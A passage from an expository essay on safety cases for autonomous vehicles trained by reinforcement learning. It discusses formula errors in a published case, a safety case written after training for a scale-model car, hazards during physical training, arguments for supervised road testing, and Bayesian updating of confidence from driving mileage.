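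Two of the printed formulas also contain slips. The properties for PRISM swap the labels for a collision and for reaching the goal, so read literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 percent of missions and arrive in at most 10 percent. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so as printed it would give the agent 10 points for a collision. The reported results fit the intended versions, and the software was presumably correct. In a real safety case, however, an assessor would have to rely on such formulas, and a model checker will calculate an answer from swapped labels without warning.

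### A safety case written afterwards

In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) wrote a safety case for a policy that other researchers had already trained. Her thesis, at York University in Toronto, concerns the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car for teaching and research. The policy was trained in the Gazebo simulator to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars approach the junction, some driving conservatively and some aggressively, at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. The real cars drove in an otherwise empty indoor test area.

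Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262, from which she derived two safety goals: preventing collisions with other vehicles and preventing unintended acceleration. She then applied stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS. She left out the stages for data, learning and verification because the policy was already trained and tested. Her case contains ten supporting documents, compared with SMIRK's 34.

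One requirement is that the car avoids collisions at least 96 percent of the time. By the rule of three, supporting that figure at 95 percent confidence would take about 75 crossings without a collision. Sivakumar's evidence comes from the original researchers' experiments, and the deployment argument describes four scenarios in which the cars got through safely. No independent team looked for situations in which the policy would fail. A test like the starts near the obstacle might have found some.

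Developers who write the safety case after training already have results, so they can also easily choose a pass mark that the system meets, even without intending to. Under AMLAS-RL, they write the requirements before training, so a policy can fail them, as the delivery vehicle's did.

A safety case written after training is better than none, and many companies will have trained their policies before anyone asked for one. Sivakumar's work shows that writing one late can at least make hazards, requirements and assumptions explicit, so that others can criticise them. She also proposes repeating the analysis whenever the system changes, but her thesis doesn't include an example of such a change.

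### Nobody assesses the training

Paterson and colleagues limit AMLAS to requirements that affect a system's operational safety, and AMLAS-RL inherits that limit. Its requirements concern the finished component in operation, and none of its six stages includes an analysis of who could be hurt while a physical vehicle is being trained.

This did no harm in the case of the delivery vehicle, because it was trained entirely in simulation. But Imrie and colleagues expect some systems to need further training on the physical vehicle to close the gap between the simulator and reality. They ask whether that training would produce suitable data but don't call for a hazard analysis of it.

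The delivery vehicle's developers could meet every requirement in the safety case and still have exposed their staff to most of the danger before the first delivery. Imrie and colleagues included a collision limit partly because recovering a damaged vehicle puts staff at risk, and staff would face the same risk after a collision in physical training. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of 500 training episodes on a real vehicle ended in a collision, so that staff had to recover it 125 times. At the collision rate of 5.4 percent from the general verification, that many recoveries would take about 2,300 missions in service.

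The training plan requires the team to count collisions, but the team uses the count to judge whether the agent is learning. Developers could adapt the plan fairly easily by adding a limit on expected injuries, a hazard analysis for the site and conditions for stopping. They would then need an argument that those measures work.

### Arguing for a test on the road

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, outlined such an argument for supervised test vehicles in general, not for cars that learn as they drive. In their view, a credible case has to show that the safety driver is alert and can respond in time, that the driver handles the automation's failures adequately, and that those failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

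The claim that the safety driver was alert was false on the evening of the Tempe crash, when the Uber operator was looking down. The claim about the failures is less obvious, because it depends on how suddenly they happen as well as how often. A car that drifts slowly towards the line every minute is much easier to supervise than one that makes a sudden full-lock turn once a week, because no driver could catch the turn in time. Kendall and colleagues in effect made the claim about failures more plausible when they tuned their exploration noise so that the safety driver could anticipate the car.

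Koopman and Osyk add that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. A safety case for testing can therefore become invalid even as the car improves. With a learning agent, this could happen within one session. On the Tianjin campus, for example, a driver who had relaxed as takeovers became less frequent would have faced a burst of dangerous errors when Li and colleagues added pedestrians and traffic. A safety case for that training would need a rule for such changes, for example that the team must stop and brief the driver before adding traffic.

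### Two cases for one car

A company that trains a car on a road and later releases it without a driver needs an argument for each activity. Some of the claims differ:

| Subject of the claim | Case for training with a safety driver | Case for driverless release |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Every policy that training may produce, with exploration noise | One frozen policy |
| Dangerous errors | A person can notice and correct them | They are rare enough with nobody to correct them |
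| Fallback | The safety driver takes over in time | The car reaches a safe state by itself |
| Updates | No update makes the car too unpredictable for the driver | No update enters service without a new review |
| Exposure | A limited distance on stated routes | All the driving in the operational design domain |
| Acceptable harm | A total for the whole training programme, counted separately for staff and the public | A rate in service, for passengers and other road users |

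The safety cases for training and deployment both need claims that the vehicle's brakes work, its steering follows commands and its computer detects its own faults. If the released car keeps the shield it trained with, both cases can also use the proof of the shield's rules. They can share most of the description of the roads if the car trains where it will later operate.

A claim that appears in the safety cases for both training and release may need stronger evidence in one than in the other. An agent that experiments with following lorries closely during training may need brakes developed to a higher integrity level than the released car does. Other components, such as the sensors, need stronger evidence for release, because a driverless car has no safety driver to stop for a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

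Crash records from training are particularly hard to use as evidence about the deployed vehicle, because they reflect the car and the safety driver together, and the safety case must show how the car performs alone. Suppose the finished policy makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres, and an alert safety driver misses 1 in 50 of them. With the driver, one error goes uncorrected every 50,000 kilometres. Without the driver, the rate is one every 1,000 kilometres, although the policy is the same.

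According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, some companies drive a certain distance with a safety driver and without a crash, then use that record to justify driving further without a safety driver. Participants at the seminar disagreed about whether this was responsible. They also noted that a manufacturer can explain away a crash as a freak event or as something the next version has fixed, and that the calculation assumes identical software throughout. That assumption is false for a car that was learning during the supervised miles.

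The proposed remedy was to start with a strong safety case and update the confidence in its claims with results from the road. Suppose the case justifies 90 percent confidence that a car has one serious crash per 100 million miles, with the remaining 10 percent assigned to a rate of one per million. After 3 million driverless miles without a serious crash, confidence in the lower rate rises to about 99 percent. With one serious crash over the same distance, it falls to about 64 percent.

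This makes good use of limited mileage, but the result depends on the initial confidence of 90 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the same clean record gives only about 95 percent. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the initial confidence would have to come from evidence like the delivery vehicle's: simulations, difficult test situations and an independent team's attempts to make it fail. Nobody has an established way to turn such results into a percentage, so two honest assessors could start from very different numbers.
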